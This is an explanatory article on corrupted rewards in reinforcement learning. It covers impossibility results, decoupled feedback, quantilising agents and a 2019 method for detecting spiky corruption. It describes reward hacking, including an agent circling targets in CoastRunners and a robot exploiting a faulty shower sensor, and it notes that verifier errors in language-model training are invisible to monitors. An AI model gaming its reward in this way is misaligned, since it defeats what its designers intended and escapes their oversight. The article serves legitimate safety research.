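# Detecting corrupted and spiky rewards in Markov decision processes

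## Reward corruption and the 2017 proof that it has no general solution

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number it receives at each step. This number, the reward, is the agent's only guide to what its designers want. A reward is corrupt when it differs from the value the designers meant the situation to have. This can happen because a sensor fails, a scoring program has a bug, or the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Some corrupt rewards are also spiky, meaning that they differ sharply from the rewards of similar situations. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and proved that no agent can solve it in general. They also described two partial remedies, each relying on an assumption about where and how often rewards are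 corrupt.

The usual model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step, the agent is in one of a set of states and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward, which for simplicity lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed so far, and learning means finding a policy that yields a lot of reward over time.

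OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In this example, the states are roughly the positions of the boat and the targets, the actions are steering movements, and the policy is to keep circling. The agent observed a high reward, but its true reward was close to zero if the designers wanted a boat that finishes races.

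Everitt and colleagues also describe a hypothetical household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reading. A robot that seeks reward will stand in the shower all day.

Neither case involves random noise, which most reinforcement learning methods tolerate. If a sensor reads a little too high on some visits and a little too low on others, the errors cancel, and the average of a thousand readings is close to the true value. The shower sensor makes the same error on every visit, so a thousand readings of 1 average 1, and further visits only make the agent more certain of a false number.

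### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an MDP with two reward functions in place of one. The true reward R(s) is what state s is worth by the designers' intention. The observed reward C(s) is the number that the agent receives in s. A state is corrupt if the two differ. In the shower C(s) is 1 whatever R(s) may be, while in a kitchen with a working sensor C(s) = R(s). The other components are those of an ordinary MDP: finite sets of states, actions and possible rewards, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in s′ after action a in state s. (Everitt and colleagues use C for a function that converts the true reward into the observed one, and note that specifying the observed reward directly comes to the same thing.)

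The agent knows only that its CRMDP belongs to a given class, and what it can learn depends on how wide that class is.

Performance is a matter of true reward alone. Let G(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect in world μ over t steps. The regret of π in μ is the difference between the best achievable total and its own:

regret(μ, π) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π).

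If the robot spends 1,000 steps in the shower at a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 0.8 per step by cleaning, its regret is 800. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world in the class.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible form of corruption, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

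The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻. The two have the same states, actions, transitions and observed rewards, but a state with true reward R(s) in μ has true reward 1 − R(s) in μ⁻, so the best states in one world are the worst in the other. The mirror world also belongs to the class, because the class contains every combination of true and observed rewards.

A policy can respond only to the agent's observations, which are the same in both worlds, so the agent visits the same states with the same probabilities in each. At every step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so if it collects G in μ over t steps, it collects t − G in μ⁻. If M is the most that any policy could collect in μ and m is the least, the regret in μ is M − G. The best achievable total in μ⁻ is t − m, so the regret there is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least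 one of them must be at least half of M − m. This holds for any μ in the class, including the one where M − m is largest. That largest gap is the greatest regret any policy can suffer anywhere in the class, and no policy can guarantee less than half of it.

In a world of two states, one truly worth 1 and the other 0, the lower bound on worst-case regret is half a point per step. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss and ignores its rewards already achieves this bound. Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally that no agent can outperform a random one without an assumption about the corruption. The robot's shower reward may be false, in which case it should bake cakes, but it is equally possible that the cake reward is false and the shower is as good as it looks.

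More experience does not help, because future observations, like past ones, are the same in the mirror worlds. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) retells the argument as a game with two buttons, one of which scores a point, and a scorekeeper who reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and the reports would be the same in either case for as long as the game goes on.

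The argument also applies to training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward of 1 when an automatic checker accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. They prove that the whole training record, including the gradients, has the same probability distribution in both cases, so no monitor using only the record can tell them apart.

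Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising. A class that allows every corruption function assumes no connection between observed and true reward, so an agent can hardly learn about the true reward from the observed one. It is less obvious how much of the difficulty remains when the class is much narrower.

### Treating reward as evidence

One response is to build an agent that reasons about the observed reward instead of trying to maximize it. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every world in the class, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and follows the policy with the highest expected true reward. If it comes to believe that the shower reading is false, it has no reason to stand in the shower.

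Everitt and colleagues test this agent in a deliberately easy environment. At most q states are corrupt, and the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state. Good states are plentiful: at least half of those that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on in proportion. Even so, once q is 2 or more, there are classes of worlds in which the agent's long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. An ordinary agent that maximises observed reward does equally badly.

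The construction corrupts the reward in only two states. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles in the one whose observed reward, under its prior, best indicates a high true reward. But the class also contains a world with the same observed rewards in which that state has the minimum true reward, 1/n, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The agent cannot distinguish this world from the one it believes it is in, so it never leaves the state it settled in.

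This is a worst-case result, and the proof contains no estimate of how often the worst case would occur. The agent's choice is still the best available when averaged over its own beliefs. The result may also not apply to some very even priors, since it requires the agent to strictly prefer one state to all others. But agents tend to end up where rewards are corrupted. In the boat race and shower examples, this happened because the false rewards were the highest available.

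### Decoupled feedback

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so all its information about the shower's reward comes through the sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which is decoupled feedback, meaning evidence about a state's reward that the agent can get from a different state. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen how much reward showering gives. Formally, an agent in state s receives a pair consisting of a randomly drawn state s′ and the reward of s′ as it appears from s. The second entry may be blank, because not every state can be observed from every other. In this setting, a state is corrupt if some of the rewards observed from it are false.

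Assume again that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designers may have made some other states safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory. The agent can then learn a state's true reward by observing it from a safe state, where the observation is always correct, or from more than 2q different states. Of 2q + 1 observations, at most q are false, so at least q + 1 agree on the true reward and a majority vote finds it.

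An example with two states, s₁ and s₂, illustrates the gain. Each state's reward is either 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An agent with decoupled feedback is told in both states that s₁ is worth 0 and s₂ is worth 1. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, which is 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The table lists the number of corrupt states required to explain these observations under each hypothesis about the true rewards.

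| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states needed, ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

Since at most one state is corrupt, both agents can rule out any hypothesis that requires more than one. That leaves one hypothesis for the agent with decoupled feedback and three for the ordinary agent. Two reports per state are enough in this example only because the reports happen to agree. If they had conflicted, the agent could not have told which was false, which is why the general condition requires more than 2q reports per state.

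When the condition holds for every state, the Bayesian agent's regret per step tends to zero in the long run. The proof relies on an exploration policy that moves at random until it has collected all the reports it needs, and the bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with the distance between the states farthest apart.

The source of the feedback affects how often the condition holds in practice. Everitt and colleagues think it is realistic for an agent that learns values from stories, since stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places. They also think it is realistic for an agent that sometimes receives a careful human evaluation in a safe setting. They are more doubtful about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from the actions of a human beside it, because those actions mainly give information about nearby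 states. In their counterexample, the agent misreads the human's action in one of two states and the human has no influence on what happens in the other, so all the evidence about which state the human prefers comes from the state where the agent misreads the action. If every state may be corrupt in a consistent way, the impossibility proof also applies to decoupled feedback.

The audits that Moya and colleagues propose for language models supply the same kind of missing information. An audit shows whether a particular accepted answer is correct, which rules out every hypothesis inconsistent with the result. But an agent must also use this evidence correctly, and Nik Khah found that a language model can fail to do so. He gave language models one verified result from the button game, enough to settle whether the scorekeeper was honest. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, recognised a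 dishonest scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest one dishonest in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed. The model had to reply with a single letter and could not reason in writing, so the figure does not show how current models perform when they can reason first.

### The quantilising agent

Decoupled feedback can be expensive or unavailable. The other remedy uses only the ordinary reward signal and makes the agent pursue it less strongly. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her scheme, in which an agent starts with a pool of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, and draws at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best one. If it draws from the top 10 percent, its expected cost is at most ten times that of drawing from the whole pool.

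Everitt and colleagues adapt this to states. Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, and stays there. If k states pass the threshold and at most q of them are corrupt, the agent picks an uncorrupted state with probability at least 1 − q/k, and that state gives a true reward of at least δ per step. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − q/k).

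A high threshold makes an honest pick more valuable but shortens the list, which gives the corrupt states a larger share of it. Under the assumption that good states are plentiful, at least (1 − δ)|S| states pass, where |S| is the total number of states. The best compromise is then δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With one corrupt state in 25, the square root is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. At least five states pass and at most one of them is corrupt, so the agent can expect a reward of at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per step, a regret of no more than 0.36. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the regret bound falls to about 0.06.

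Not every kind of randomness protects an agent from corrupt rewards. Suppose that one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward slightly below 1, and a hundred other actions lead to a corrupt state whose observed reward is 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, because the best-looking action and most of the random ones lead there. The quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 101 actions, so it goes to each state half of the time.

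The simple version assumes that the agent can stay in one state and keep collecting its reward, which is rarely true outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues also define a general version that samples among policies that get their reward from different states. This version would first have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they describe it as a theoretical device unsuitable for practical use.

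### The gridworld experiment

The experiment compared these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The quantilising agent was compared with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Here Q-learning took the action with the highest estimate, except for occasional random moves. The experiment also included a softmax variant, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

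| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile in every version of the grid. With four goal tiles, its average observed reward was 0.924, about the same as the quantilising agent's 0.915 at threshold 0.8, but its average true reward was only 0.009, compared with 0.765 for the quantilising agent. This grid has five tiles with observed rewards above 0.8, exactly the number the bound requires. Choosing evenly among them would yield an average true reward of 0.72, so the quantilising agent's result is close to what the theory predicts. However, the agent settles on one tile in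 each run, so about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile and earn no true reward.

With a single goal tile, the quantilising agent at threshold 0.8 earned only 0.049. The bound requires good states to be common, but only two tiles passed the threshold instead of five, so the regret limit of 0.36 did not apply. Scarcity cannot fully explain the low result, because an even choice between the two tiles would still have produced about 0.45. All three thresholds also select the same tiles, since no tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, yet the results range from 0.378 down to 0.049. The paper does not explain this variation. The program probably did not choose evenly between the tiles as the definition prescribes, so the one-goal figures are weak evidence about the agent that the theorem describes.

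### Tying observed reward to true reward

No method can do better than chance without an assumption that relates observed reward to true reward. Everitt and colleagues reject the most obvious one, that the two never differ by more than some small amount, because all of their own examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is the maximum, but the true reward is little or nothing. They instead limit the number of corrupt states, which fits the examples but doesn't help an ordinary agent identify those states. They also assume that the corruption is fixed, and leave open what happens when the agent's actions can alter it.

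*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead allows false rewards of any size but assumes that each observation has a fixed probability of being false. If that probability is small, repeated visits to a state yield mostly correct readings. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty transmission line but wrong for the shower, where the sensor fails on every visit. An agent without outside evidence can catch an error that never varies only by comparing the state with other states. The 2019 method for detecting spiky corruption does this by assuming that true reward changes only gradually between similar states.

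## The 2019 method for finding corrupt states

An agent can catch a false reward by comparing states only if it knows how much the true rewards of any two states can differ. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the designers supply this limit as a distance between the states. Their method looks for states whose observed rewards differ from those of their neighbours by more than this distance.

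The four authors, Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh, did most of the work at the second AI Safety Camp, where small teams prepare online for some weeks and then spend ten days together on a research project. They presented the paper in Macao in August 2019, at the AI Safety workshop of the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. dblp's proceedings listing, *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), includes it in a session on reinforcement learning safety alongside newer work by Everitt and Krakovna.

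### Where the smoothness assumption comes from

The idea that similar states have similar rewards comes partly from safe exploration, the study of how a robot can learn about its surroundings without entering dangerous places. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) note that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge, because an unvisited place could be dangerous however safe its surroundings are. They therefore assume that safety is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance. Suppose a rover measures a safety of 10 where it stands, L is 2 per metre and anything above 4 is safe. If the measurement is exact, every point less than 3 metres away must be safe.

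The other source is research on fairness in automated decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Its classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan can be 60 and 70 percent, but not 60 and 80.

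Mancuso and colleagues apply the limit to rewards that the agent has observed. If the rewards of two nearby states differ by more than the limit allows, at least one of those rewards must be false. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) applies the same rule to training data that an adversary may have altered. If two data points break the limit, at least one is corrupt.

### The spiky CRMDP

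Let d(s, s′) be the distance between states s and s′. A Lipschitz violation is a pair of states for which

|C(s) − C(s′)| > d(s, s′).

Call a state honest if its observed reward equals its true reward, and let V(s) measure how badly state s violates the limit. A CRMDP is spiky if it meets three conditions:

1. At least one state is honest: C(s) = R(s) for some s.
2. True reward is smooth: |R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) for every pair of states.
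3. Corrupt states rank above honest ones: V(s) > V(s′) whenever s is corrupt and s′ is honest.

A pair of honest states never violates the limit, because their observed rewards equal their true rewards, which are smooth. Every violation therefore involves a corrupt state, so an honest state can have no more violations than there are corrupt states.

Smoothness also determines which errors are certain to produce violations. If a state's observed reward is wrong by an amount e, the state conflicts with every uncorrupted state less than e/2 away. The true rewards of the two states differ by less than e/2, so their observed rewards must differ by more than e/2, which is more than the distance between the states. A large error with many uncorrupted states nearby therefore produces many violations, but a small or remote error may produce none.

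The paper offers two ways to measure V. One is to count the states with which s conflicts. The other is to add up the amounts by which the conflicts exceed the limit:

V(s) = Σ max(0, |C(s) − C(s′)| − d(s, s′)),

where the sum runs over the states s′ being compared with s. The paper prints "min" in place of "max" here, which must be a mistake. With "min", violations would contribute zero and most other pairs a negative amount, so no state could ever have a positive total.

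Whether a CRMDP is spiky can depend on whether states are ranked by the number or the total size of their violations. Suppose every true reward is 0. One corrupt state has an observed reward of 1.2 and five non-corrupt neighbours at distance 1, so it has five violations that add up to only 1. Far away, another corrupt state has an observed reward of 100 and two non-corrupt neighbours at distance 1, each of which has a single violation of size 99. By count, both corrupt states rank above all the non-corrupt ones. By total size, the two non-corrupt neighbours of the second corrupt state rank far above the first corrupt state, so the ranking condition fails.

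### The detection algorithm

The algorithm needs only the observed rewards and the distances:

1. Compute V for every state, comparing it with all the others, and sort the states from highest to lowest.
2. Take the state at the top of the list and recompute its V against the states that remain.
3. If the result is above zero, mark the state as corrupt, remove it and go on to the next.
4. If the result is zero, stop and return the marked states.

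Mancuso and colleagues prove that in a spiky CRMDP this procedure returns exactly the corrupt states. The ranking condition puts all corrupt states before all honest ones. As long as a corrupt state remains, its V is higher than an honest state's V, which is at least zero, so the algorithm marks the corrupt state. Once only honest states are left, there are no violations among them, so the next recount gives zero and the algorithm stops.

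The argument requires corrupt states to have a positive V in both the first count and the recounts. Suppose that two corrupt states conflict only with each other. Each starts with one violation and every honest state with none, so the initial ranking is correct. But when the algorithm removes one of the pair, the other's count drops to zero and it goes undetected. This cannot happen if every corrupt state conflicts with at least one honest state, since the honest states stay on the list until the end.

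Recounting also matters for the honest states, because many of them have violations at the start only because they are near a corrupt state. A rule that marked as corrupt every state that had a violation would discard these honest states too.

### The Corners grid

The paper illustrates the method on a five-by-five grid called Corners. Distance is Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. Two of the corner cells are corrupt, each with an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6.

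A cell next to one of these corners has a true reward between 5 and 7, because it is one step from a cell whose true reward is 6. Its observed reward is therefore at least 4 below the corner's 11, but the distance allows a difference of only 1. The corner's error of 5 guarantees a violation with each of the five honest cells less than 2.5 steps away. The rewards in this grid produce three more violations further out, so each false corner has eight violations with a total size of 17.

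The two corners do not conflict, since both have an observed reward of 11. Of the 300 pairs of cells in the grid, 16 are violations, and each pairs a false corner with an honest cell. With only two corrupt states, no honest cell can have more than two violations, and the largest total violation for any honest cell is 4. The ranking condition therefore holds by either measure.

The algorithm starts with one of the corners, finds eight violations and removes that corner. The other corner still has all eight of its own violations, so the algorithm removes it too. The next cell on the list may have started with two violations, but both were with the corners. The algorithm recounts, finds none, and returns the two false corners.

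### Why the mirror-world argument no longer applies

Smoothness alone does not rule out the mirror world of the No Free Lunch theorem, because reversing the true rewards does not change how much they differ between states.

The ranking condition excludes the mirror world in Corners. Subtracting every true reward from 17 makes the two corners truly worth 11, so their observed rewards are correct and those of the other 23 cells are false. Violations depend only on observed rewards and distances, so the corners still have eight each, and the cells that are now corrupt still have at most two. This mirror world is therefore not spiky, and an agent that knows its world is spiky can rule it out.

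The requirement of at least one honest state rules out a case that the ranking condition allows. If every observed reward is correct, there are no violations, and every state in the mirror world may be corrupt. The ranking condition then holds trivially because there is no honest state to compare with the corrupt ones.

The algorithm computes the set of corrupt states from the observed rewards and distances alone, so two spiky worlds that agree on both must have the same corrupt states. The true rewards of those states may still differ between the two worlds, which the later step of replacing the false rewards has to address.

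### Ties and false majorities

The guarantee covers only spiky worlds, and some very small worlds are not spiky. In the table, states x, y and z are all at distance 1 from one another, and V is the number of violations.

| Observed rewards | Violations | State marked corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 5 | x 1, y 1 | whichever comes first in the list |
| x = 0, y = 5, z = 0.5 | x 1, y 2, z 1 | y |
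| x = 0, y = 5, z = 5 | x 2, y 1, z 1 | x |

With two states, the scores always tie because a violation counts equally against both. They still tie if the algorithm measures the size of the violation instead. At least one of the rewards is false, but the data are not enough to tell which. The algorithm marks one state anyway, and the choice depends on how it sorts equal scores.

If only two states disagree, looking for the smallest repair also fails to show which one is corrupt, since changing either would work. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) describes a graph that joins every pair of points that violates the smoothness condition. The fewest values one must change to make the function smooth equals the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line in this graph. In Corners, that set is the two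 false corners, since leaving one out would mean including all eight cells that conflict with it.

A third state breaks the tie, but it may support the wrong reward. If y and z are both corrupt, the algorithm discards x, the only uncorrupted state, and keeps the two false rewards. The household robot could meet this problem if the short circuit lasted while the robot moved around the shower, because several neighbouring states would then show the same maximum reading.

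False rewards that conflict with one another do much less harm. Suppose ten states are all at distance 1 from each other. Two are honest, with observed rewards of 0, and eight are corrupt, with observed rewards of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. Each corrupt state conflicts with all nine others, but each honest state conflicts with only the eight corrupt ones. The ranking condition therefore holds, and the algorithm finds all eight corrupt states even though they are a large majority. A majority vote over decoupled feedback could not tolerate so many errors.

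An agent cannot check the ranking condition, because the condition compares corrupt states with honest ones and the agent does not know which are which. It can check whether the marked states had more violations than the rest. This test reveals the tie in the two-state case. In the last row of the table, however, x has two violations and the others have one each, and the counts would be the same if x really were the corrupt state. The designers therefore have to know from some other source that false rewards in their environment do not support one another.

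### False hills and genuine prizes

The algorithm misses corruption that changes gradually enough to stay within the limit. Take five states in a row, one step apart, each with a true reward of 1 but with observed rewards of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Neighbours differ by 1, and the two ends differ from the middle by 2 over two steps, so no pair violates the limit. The algorithm stops at once and returns nothing, and an agent that follows the observed reward settles in the middle, where the observed reward is three times the true one. With enough states, the observed reward can climb to any height in this way. A sensor that reads gradually higher as the robot approaches the shower would produce this pattern, whereas one that fails only under the water produces a spike.

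The opposite mistake occurs when a true reward is a spike. Suppose a goal cell is worth 10 and every other cell is worth 0. The goal conflicts with every cell up to nine steps away, and the algorithm removes it as corrupt. The proof does not cover this case because it breaks the smoothness condition, but tasks are commonly set up this way, with a reward only for reaching the goal. Everitt and colleagues remark that rewards in practice are often sparse.

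The designers can allow the prize by increasing the distance between cells. If each step counts as 10, a goal worth 10 can be next to a cell worth 0 without a violation, but so can a false reward of 10. In Corners, counting each step as 6 would hide both false corners, because the largest possible difference between a corner and the cell next to it is 11 − 5 = 6. A single distance cannot allow genuine spikes and still catch false ones of the same size in the same places.

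### Supplying the distance

The distance has to be in the same units as reward, so if the rewards are rescaled, the distance must be too. If rewards in Corners were between 0 and 1 and each step still counted as a distance of 1, no two cells could conflict.

The agent cannot compute a suitable distance from the rewards it observes. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) studies the bisimulation metric, a widely used measure of how alike two states are. For each action, the metric adds the difference in reward between the states to a term for the difference in where the action leads, then takes the largest sum. An agent that computed this metric from observed rewards would never find a violation, because the distance between two states would always be at least as large as the difference in their observed rewards. The agent cannot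 compute the metric from true rewards because it does not know them.

Physical distance is the obvious substitute in a grid. García and Fernández (2014) use straight-line distance between states in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, but they acknowledge that it works poorly for many problems. They restrict their experiments to tasks where others had already used it successfully, such as parking a car and balancing a pole.

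Dwork and colleagues met the same difficulty in fairness research. They expected the measure of distance between people to come from outside the system, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organization, and they considered justifying access to such a measure one of the hardest parts of their framework. In the 2019 method, the designers must say how quickly true reward can change from state to state, even though they could not reliably specify the reward itself.

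## Learning from repaired rewards: guarantees and experiments

An agent that knows which states are corrupt still does not know their true rewards. Smoothness limits what those rewards can be, because the true reward of a corrupt state must be close to the rewards of the uncorrupted states around it. Mancuso and colleagues use this limit to calculate the smallest and largest true reward each corrupt state could have. They then replace its false reward with the smallest and train an ordinary learning algorithm on the repaired rewards.

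### Bounds on the true reward

Suppose that an honest state y has a reward of 7 and lies at distance 1 from a corrupt state x. The true reward of x must then be between 6 and 8. Every honest state sets a range like this, and the true reward of x has to lie in all of them. The lower Lipschitz bound is the highest of the minimums, and the upper Lipschitz bound is the lowest of the maximums:

lower(x) = max over honest y of (R(y) − d(x, y))

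upper(x) = min over honest y of (R(y) + d(x, y))

The agent can compute both bounds from the observed rewards of the honest states. If x is honest, both bounds equal R(x), so the repair changes only the rewards of corrupt states.

The table shows the observed rewards in the Corners grid. The agent starts in row 1, column 1. The true rewards of the two false corners are in brackets.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
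|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 (6) |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 5 | 11 (6) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The corrupted cell in the top-right corner has two neighbours, worth 7 and 6. Its true reward is at least 6 because of the first neighbour and at most 7 because of the second. No other uncorrupted cell narrows this range.

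The gap between the bounds is at most twice the distance to the nearest honest state. The bounds are therefore close together for a corrupt state surrounded by honest ones, but may be too far apart to be useful for one in the middle of a large corrupt patch.

### A limit on regret

Proposition 2 in the paper limits regret to the sum of these gaps along the path the agent chooses. The reasoning is simplest for an agent that takes the path with the highest total upper bound. The best path's true value is at most its own upper total, which is at most the chosen path's upper total. The chosen path's true value is at least its lower total. The agent's regret is therefore at most the difference between the upper and lower totals of the path it took.

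A different limit on regret applies to an agent that chooses by the lower bounds. Suppose it can choose between an uncorrupted state worth 5 and a corrupt state with bounds of 4 and 10 and a true reward of 10. It chooses the uncorrupted state, where the gap between the bounds is zero, and gets 5 less than it could have. By a similar argument, its regret is at most the sum of the gaps along the best path, which the agent may not know.

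Mancuso and colleagues admit that their limit can be too loose to be useful. In Corners, the best eight-step path is worth 64 and the worst is worth 48, so no agent can lose more than 16. If a corrupt cell had a gap of 4 and an agent spent five steps there, the limit would be at least 20, which is more than any agent could lose.

They suggest using the gaps to decide which state to ask a supervisor about. A wide gap means the agent knows little about a state, and a reliable answer closes it. The answer can also narrow the gaps of nearby corrupt states, since the agent can then use the state as it would use an honest one. One question about a state in the middle of a corrupt patch might therefore narrow many of the gaps there. If the agent can ask about a state from a different one, this is a form of decoupled feedback, but the agent would need it for only a few states.

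### Why the lower bound is safe

The paper's main guarantee for learning (Proposition 3) is that if some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state, any policy that is optimal for the lower bounds is also optimal for the true rewards.

The proof uses the fact that the lower bound never exceeds the true reward and equals it in every honest state. Let π* be an optimal policy that avoids the corrupt states, and let G be its true return, the total true reward it collects. Because π* visits only honest states, its return under the lower bounds is also G. A policy that is optimal for the lower bounds must therefore have a return of at least G under them. Its true return is at least as high, and no policy can have a true return above G, so the policy is also optimal for the true reward.

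Training on the upper bounds would not give the same guarantee, because a corrupt state could look better than the best uncorrupted one when its true reward is much lower. The lower bound can only make a corrupt state look worse than it is, which does no harm as long as the agent has an equally good route around it.

An agent cannot check in advance that such a route exists. In the example with the honest state worth 5, the only optimal choice was the corrupt state, which the agent avoided because its lower bound was 4. But the proof also works if the optimal policy visits corrupt states whose lower bounds equal their true rewards. One of the paper's two experiments depends on this.

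### Checking one trajectory at a time

The detection algorithm compares every state with every other, so it needs a complete list of observed rewards. A learning agent usually has only the rewards from the states it has just passed through. The paper's second algorithm therefore works on one trajectory at a time, which is the sequence of states and actions in a single attempt at the task. It looks for corrupt states in the trajectory, replaces their rewards with lower bounds, and passes the repaired trajectory to the learning algorithm, which can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

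This requires a stronger ranking condition, under which corrupt states must have more violations than honest ones within each trajectory, not only in the world as a whole. A corrupt state that conflicts with twelve honest states is easy to find on the full list, but a trajectory that contains it may include only one of those twelve. The two states then have one violation each, and the algorithm may discard the honest one.

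Corners meets the stronger condition. To reach a false corner, the agent has to pass through cells two steps and one step away from it. Both conflict with the corner, so the corner always has at least two violations. An eight-step trajectory is too short to visit both false corners, so an honest cell on it can have at most one violation. However, the count has to treat repeated visits to a cell as one. If the agent stayed in the corner for five steps and each step counted separately, an honest cell beside it would collect five violations and rank above the corner.

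A single trajectory may also give a weaker lower bound than necessary. An agent that walks along the top row of Corners sees only cells worth 6 before it reaches the false corner, so the best bound it can compute there is 5, whereas the full list would give 6. The guarantee still holds, because 5 is below the true reward and honest states keep their rewards. But the repaired reward of a state depends on which other states the agent visited, which may slow learning.

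### Results on the two grids

Mancuso and colleagues tested the trajectory version with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that collects trajectories, makes the more successful actions more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. They compared plain PPO, which learned from the observed rewards, with PPO trained on repaired rewards. They also trained a third agent on the true rewards to show how fast PPO learns without corruption.

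In Corners, plain PPO collected an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. Both numbers fit a walk along the edge to a false corner. The agent crosses three cells worth 6 and then spends five steps in the corner, so it observes 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73. The corner is truly worth 6, so the true return is 8 × 6 = 48. No path has a higher observed return or a lower true return, so PPO had fully maximized the observed return, but the false rewards made that the wrong objective.

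The corrected agent reached the optimal true return of 64. The best path zigzags from the starting cell to the opposite corner and collects rewards of 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. The corrected agent took 1.81 times as many episodes to learn this path as PPO with true rewards did.

Corners tests detection more than repair. The best path stays far from the false corners, and the agent would leave that path only if a corner appeared to be worth more than 9.2. Once the algorithm had marked the corners, replacing their rewards with 0 would have left the best path unchanged.

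In the second grid, OnTheWay, two cells next to the centre (row 3, column 4 and row 4, column 3 in the table) have a false observed reward of 11. This grid is harder because every optimal path crosses one of these cells, so Proposition 3 does not apply. Even so, the corrected agent again reached 64, this time using 2.08 times as many episodes as PPO with true rewards.

It succeeded because the bounds recover the true reward exactly. Each false cell has a neighbour worth 9, so its true reward is at least 8, and a neighbour worth 7, so its true reward is at most 8. The bounds meet in this way wherever the true reward rises through a corrupt state at the maximum rate the distance allows. Where the reward changes more slowly, as at the edge of Corners, a gap remains between the bounds.

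The paper's figure gives a true reward of 6 for these cells, which must be a mistake. A cell worth 6 just one step from a cell worth 9 would break the smoothness condition. It would also reduce the best possible return to 62, but the agent scored 64. Both problems disappear if the true reward is 8.

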